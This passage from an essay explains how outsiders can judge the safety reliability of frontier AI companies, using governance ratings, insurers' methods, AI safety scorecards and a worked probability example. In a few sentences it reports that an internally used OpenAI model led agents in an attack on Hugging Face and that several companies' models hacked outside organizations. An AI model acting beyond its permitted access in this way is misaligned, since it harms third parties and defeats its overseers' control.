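The checklist would flag most frontier AI companies. A strict assessor could give OpenAI all 45 points for mistakes because of its spending commitments, rapid growth and bet on data centers. Anthropic has plenty of cash but could still get 30 points for its commitments and its bet on computing. The checklist also gives up to 14 points for a dominant founder, which may count the same fact more than once, since an autocrat who chairs the board usually has a passive board.

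Statistical scores avoid some of this guesswork. The finance professor Edward Altman started with 22 financial ratios for 66 manufacturers, half of which had failed, and kept the five that best predicted failure, according to the accountancy body ACCA. The Bank of England tried a similar score, and its *Techniques for assessing corporate financial strength* says the score had some value for choosing which companies to examine by conventional methods.

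Simple points systems can still do well. Walker built one to detect fraud and found its results comparable to those of more complex statistical methods. So an outsider needn't worry much about whether an item deserves three points or four. Choosing the right items and counting each fact only once probably matter more.

### Governance ratings that barely predicted anything

After Enron collapsed, demand grew for commercial ratings of how well companies were governed. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) combined 64 variables into one score. GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) scored companies on hundreds of yes-or-no questions. Analysts at The Corporate Library graded companies from A to F using their own judgment, and Audit Integrity looked mainly for suspicious patterns in accounts.

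*Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) compared the four firms' ratings from the end of 2005 with what happened to the companies over roughly the next two years. Only the ISS and GMI ratings agreed with each other to any real extent, with a correlation of 0.48, though all four should have agreed if they measured good governance. The correlations between the other pairs ranged from about −0.01 to 0.08, so one firm's rating of a company was almost no help in guessing another's.

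| Rating | Restatements | Class-action lawsuits | Stock returns above those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Integrity | Fewer at highly rated companies | Fewer | Higher |
| GMI | Fewer | Fewer, but only after adjusting for other factors | No clear link |
| The Corporate Library | No clear link | No clear link after adjusting | Higher in some tests |
| ISS | No clear link | No clear link after adjusting | No clear link |

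GMI's rating was the best at predicting restatements, but it added very little to ordinary facts such as size and debt. Of 1,489 companies, 108 later restated their accounts. A model using only those ordinary facts flagged 98 companies, 11 of them correctly. With GMI's rating added, it flagged 240, 28 of them correctly. The number of correct flags rose mostly because the model flagged more companies. The share of flags that were correct rose only from 11.2% to 11.7%, and the likelihood ratio from about 1.6 to about 1.7.

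Audit Integrity's rating helped slightly more with lawsuits. With it, the model identified 43 of the 191 sued companies instead of 34, but also produced 28 more false alarms. Daines and colleagues tested these models on the same data they had used to build them, so the ratings would probably do worse on new companies.

The researchers concluded that the ratings fell well short of the firms' claims, and the published version of their paper reached the same conclusion in 2010. ISS's voting advice to shareholders was also only weakly related to its own ratings. Gow advised the firms' clients not to pay for "this stuff," according to Gwynne's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*.

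These firms had data on thousands of companies and easily counted outcomes. AI scorecards lack both, so a precise-looking grade for an AI company deserves at least as much skepticism as theirs.

### What insurers want to know

Insurers who cover directors and officers against shareholder lawsuits lose money if they misjudge a company. Baker and Griffith (2007), in *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, interviewed 41 people in the US market to find out what these insurers look at. The interviewees included 21 underwriters, who decide whether to insure a company and on what terms.

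Underwriters start with the company's industry, size, share price swings and accounts. One said that the job was more about avoiding losers than picking winners. Unlike many investors, underwriters dislike very fast growth, because they lose money if the company does badly and gain nothing extra if it does very well.

Insurers then look at how the company is run. They care about board independence mostly as a clue to whether anyone can restrain the chief executive. Many said "culture" and "character" mattered at least as much as formal structure. By this they meant things like whether bad news reaches senior managers and the board, and whether staff follow the written rules. A pay package that looks too generous suggests the board can't say no. One insurer kept a database of directors and officers whom shareholders had previously sued, and distinguished minor cases from complete corporate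 meltdowns.

Outsiders can ask an AI company the same questions, but they will get less reliable answers than underwriters do. Underwriters meet senior managers under confidentiality agreements and can try to cancel a policy if the company lied in its application, although one lawyer told the researchers that insurers rarely win such cases. Statements that a company makes under a legal duty to be truthful, such as those in Anthropic's prospectus, are the nearest public equivalent and deserve more weight than a blog post.

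It is unclear how well the insurers' method works. Some used mathematical models, while a former underwriter recalled sitting around a table with colleagues and picking a number. *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* found that Canadian companies' premiums were related to measures of their governance, so insurers there seemed to consider governance when setting prices. But *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on a later book by Baker and Griffith, reports that insurers don't vary premiums with risk or monitor the directors they cover. Even an accurate premium would measure only the risk of a lawsuit by shareholders, who might not sue over a danger that mainly threatened other people.

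### The current scorecards of AI companies

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 |
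|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The experts could weight the indicators within each area as they liked, but the six areas count equally. If an expert weighted the indicators within an area evenly, each of the four on governance would make up about 4.2% of the overall grade, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%.

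Much of the grade depends on what companies publish. Two of the six areas, safety frameworks and information sharing, mainly assess documents and disclosures. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and answering is itself one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a halt to superintelligence development, but a company could decline to sign it and still be careful with its models.

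A few indicators relate much more directly to safety reliability. One, new in this edition, covers how companies respond to serious incidents. Another compares how companies treat whistleblowers with their whistleblowing policies. The experts found Meta's policy reasonable but its record worse, partly because Meta had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing the company. An outsider will learn more from these two indicators than from the overall grade.

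SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how SaferAI scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. These scores predate Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

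Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives low scores to careful companies that publish little and high scores to careless ones that promise a lot. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. A company's conduct can differ from what it writes. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. xAI then released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability, and the final framework left the limits out.

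The two scorecards rank the five companies they both cover in the same order, except for whether Meta or Google DeepMind comes third. This is much closer agreement than Daines and colleagues found among governance ratings. But the two scorecards are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks.

### Testing the scorecards against later events

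There seems to be no published test of whether either scorecard predicts safety failures. Such a test would be difficult with so few companies, and simply comparing grades with incident counts would be misleading. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. All four of its top-ranked companies have since admitted that their models hacked outside organizations, while no comparable case seems to have come to light at the bottom three. The comparison would therefore suggest that better grades predict more failures, when the top companies may simply have more capable models and disclose more.

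A fairer test would use the failures defined earlier, such as late disclosure and broken commitments, and would run for several years. Until someone runs such a test, a good grade should barely change an estimate of how reliably a company handles safety.

The experts' comments may be more useful than their grades. The experts rated OpenAI highest for testing its models, but noted that outsiders had finished testing a model only after OpenAI's staff had been using it widely. They advised OpenAI to check for dangers before broad internal use. In July, a model that OpenAI had kept for internal use led the attack on Hugging Face. Readers who saw only OpenAI's C would not have known to ask whether it checked models for dangers before its staff used them widely.

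### The signs side by side

The table below compares the main signs. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence for each sign, not measurements. The last column shows how easily a company could look better without behaving better.

| Sign | Evidence on fraud | Direct evidence on safety | Visible to outsiders? | Tells AI companies apart? | Easy to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder control or a weak board | Moderate but mixed | Mostly individual cases | Yes, at listed companies | A little | Yes, by adding nominally independent directors |
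| Someone has refused the chief executive and kept their job | Indirect, from risk managers at banks | Mostly individual cases | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Fast growth or a soaring valuation | Moderate | Some, from mines during price booms | Yes | No | Partly |
| Fixed commitments or a need for new investors | Moderate | Moderate, from injuries, crashes and recalls | Partly | Yes | Not for long |
| Prestige spending | Weak | None | Partly | No | Yes |
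| A conflict of interest hidden from the board | Mostly individual cases | None | Rarely | Yes | Yes, until someone reveals it |
| Specific, checkable complaints from employees | Moderate | Some | Partly | Yes | Partly, by discouraging complaints |
| Retaliation against people who report problems | Limited | Moderate, from state laws | Partly | Yes | Yes, by giving another reason |
| Statements that independent records contradict | Moderate | Mostly individual cases | Partly | Yes | No, if the records are truly independent |
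| A good published safety policy | Weak, judging by governance ratings | None | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The signs that outsiders can see most easily tend to be the least useful for comparing AI companies. Anyone can look up a founder's voting power or a company's valuation, but most companies look alike on these. Knowing that a chief executive had to accept a refusal would be much more informative, but such refusals usually happen in private. An outsider with limited time would learn more from checking dates, complaints and outside evaluators' reports than from biographies and share prices.

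### A worked judgment

Suppose an invented AI company called Larkfield has a 20% chance of a serious safety failure this year, before anyone considers the signs. An outsider then learns three things:

- A former tester says that managers cut the testing time for a new model from eight weeks to two (likelihood ratio 1.5).
- A newspaper, citing unnamed insiders, reports the same cut (1.5).
- An outside evaluator finds that Larkfield's account of an earlier incident left out a warning from its own staff (3).

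All of these numbers are assumptions. A ratio of 3 is close to what the best accounting and speech models achieved for fraud, but nobody has measured a ratio for AI safety.

A 20% chance means odds of 0.25. If the three signs are independent, the new odds are:

0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 1.69

Odds of 1.69 are a probability of 1.69 / 2.69, or 63%. But the newspaper's source may be the same former tester. In that case the first two signs are one fact seen twice, and it should count only once:

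0.25 × 1.5 × 3 = 1.125

That gives 53%. The table adds the results for an outsider who starts from 5%.

| Starting chance | Three independent signs | First two signs are one fact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 53% |
| 5% | 26% | 19% |

The starting chance matters most. Lowering it from 20% to 5% divides the odds by 4.75. Ignoring the evaluator's finding would divide the odds by 3, lowering the final chance from 63% to 36%. Treating the two reports of rushed testing as one fact divides the odds by 1.5. Within the range of starting chances suggested earlier for AI companies, 10% to 30%, three independent signs could give a final chance anywhere from 43% to 74%.

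However, every company gets the same starting chance, so it can't change how they rank. An outsider choosing between Larkfield and a rival should focus on the evaluator's finding. Someone deciding whether Larkfield is safe enough to use at all also has to consider the starting chance.

Signs the outsider looked for and didn't find can also change the result. Suppose a sign appears at 30% of companies that fail and 10% of those that don't. Seeing it multiplies the odds of failure by 3, while its absence multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the outsider checked for three more signs of this kind at Larkfield and found none, the estimate would fall from 63% to 44%. Anyone who records only the bad signs will eventually become suspicious of every company they study. But a missing sign counts only if the outsider would probably have seen it had it been there, which is rarely true of a company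 as private as DeepSeek.

Whether to act on the answer depends on the cost. Suppose a hospital could switch from Larkfield to another supplier for $100,000, and expects a serious failure to cost it $400,000. Switching is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 25%, assuming the new supplier is safe. The hospital should switch at 53% but not at 19%, so its decision depends on a starting chance that nobody knows precisely. It could look for a cheaper precaution that makes sense at either figure, such as keeping Larkfield's model away from patient records.

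### How the judgment goes wrong

**Hindsight** makes old signs look more obvious than they were. Daines and colleagues quote The Corporate Library's claim that it had identified Enron's and WorldCom's boards as likely to have problems well before those companies collapsed. When they tested its ratings on later companies, they found no link between the ratings and restatements. The Future of Life Institute's advice to OpenAI about internal use also looks prescient now, but it was one of about 30 recommendations to nine companies, and some of them were bound to fit later events. A list of successes that leaves out false alarms is a sign of hindsight. Recording each estimate, with its date and reasons, before the outcome is known guards against this.

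**Counting one fact twice** is easy because the same fact can appear in a news story, a lawsuit and a scorecard. For each pair of signs, it helps to ask whether both would disappear if one document or witness were wrong. If so, they should share a single likelihood ratio. If they only partly overlap, their combined ratio should fall between that single ratio and the product of their separate ratios. In the Larkfield example, if the newspaper had also seen a schedule showing the shorter tests, the combined ratio might be 2, between 1.5 for one sign and 2.25 for two independent signs.

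Judging by reputation is harder to notice in oneself. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute knew which company they were grading, and almost all outsiders know which company they are judging too. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. An observer who considers this honest realism at Anthropic and cynicism at Meta should be able to name a difference in what the companies did, such as how openly each announced the change. If swapping only the names changes the verdict, the verdict comes from reputation. A friend can help by removing the names from a short list of facts before the observer gives each fact a ratio.

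**Companies also try to look better on whatever the scorecards measure.** The Future of Life Institute wants its index to put reputational pressure on companies, which may well improve safety but also rewards them for improving their paperwork. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting each of its peers' best commitments would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Because these ratings cover only documents, a company could reach that score by copying its rivals' promises without running any more tests.

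Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's latest index, and the institute noted a more detailed safety framework among the improvements. That may reflect real progress. If a company were only polishing its policies, its policy scores would rise while its testing times, late reports and treatment of critics stayed the same. Conduct should count for more than scores when the two diverge.

### Companies that had the signs and did not fail

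A warning sign is useful only if it is more common in companies that fail than in similar companies that don't, which is easy to miss when studying only failures. Elizabeth Holmes at Theranos, Sam Bankman-Fried at FTX and John Rigas at Adelphia were all dominant founders. But if eight out of ten notorious frauds had a dominant founder, and eight out of ten similar, honest companies did too, having one would not help predict fraud.

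Some very successful companies once looked alarming. In 2000, Amazon had never made an annual profit, owed about $2 billion, and had its founder, Jeff Bezos, as both chair and chief executive. Federal Express nearly failed in its early years, when it was deep in debt and had staked everything on an overnight delivery network that no one had tried at that scale. The debt and the network alone would have given it 30 points on Argenti's checklist, above the danger mark of 25.

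A fair comparison uses a list made before the outcomes were known. In 2015, for example, lists of the most valuable private technology companies included Theranos alongside Airbnb, Palantir, SpaceX and Stripe. Founders ran all five companies, and all five valuations had risen quickly, so neither sign could have singled out Theranos. The lack of published evidence that its technology worked was a better warning sign, because the other companies' customers could see whether a rocket reached orbit or a payment went through.

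However, a company can survive and still be unsafe. Facebook became one of the world's most valuable companies under a founder whom other shareholders couldn't outvote, and regulators still accused it of breaking a privacy order. Anyone testing whether founder control predicts safety failures would have to check surviving companies for those failures too, even the most valuable ones.

This comparison is hardest to make for frontier AI companies, because founders lead or control nearly all of them and most are growing very quickly. Comparing them with young companies in other dangerous industries, such as rocketry or biotechnology, would help, but nobody seems to have done this systematically.

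### When to look again

Insurers decide in advance which events will make them reconsider a policy. Baker and Griffith report that many directors' and officers' policies end within 60 days if the company makes an acquisition above a set size, often 10% to 25% of its assets, unless the insurer and the company renegotiate. If another company buys the insured one, the policy ends when the deal closes. A big merger changes the company that the insurer assessed.

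An outsider can set similar triggers for AI companies. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 would have been one. Others include:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The company says a model has reached a danger threshold in its own policy | Whether it applies the extra safeguards or rewrites the policy |
| A head of safety leaves, or a seat on an oversight body stays empty | Who can still refuse the chief executive |
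| A share sale, a stock market listing or the loss of a major customer | Cash, commitments and testing times |
| A safety promise changes shortly before a launch | Whether the old promise would have delayed the model |
| An outsider reveals an incident | When the company knew, and whether it had told anyone |
| A regulator, court or evaluator publishes findings | Every earlier estimate that relied on the company's account |
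| The safety team blocks a release and its members keep their jobs | Whether earlier doubts about its independence still hold |

Most of these events call for a small change to the latest estimate, unless it already accounts for them. After a change of control, it is better to return to the starting probability and decide which of the old signs still apply, because much of the old evidence concerned people who no longer make the decisions.

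Some checks should happen on a schedule, because a company that hides its problems may never set off a trigger. A quarterly check is reasonable for OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which published several important disclosures between July and October 2026. The evidence date of a scorecard also needs checking, since a grade published in July may describe the company as it was in early June.
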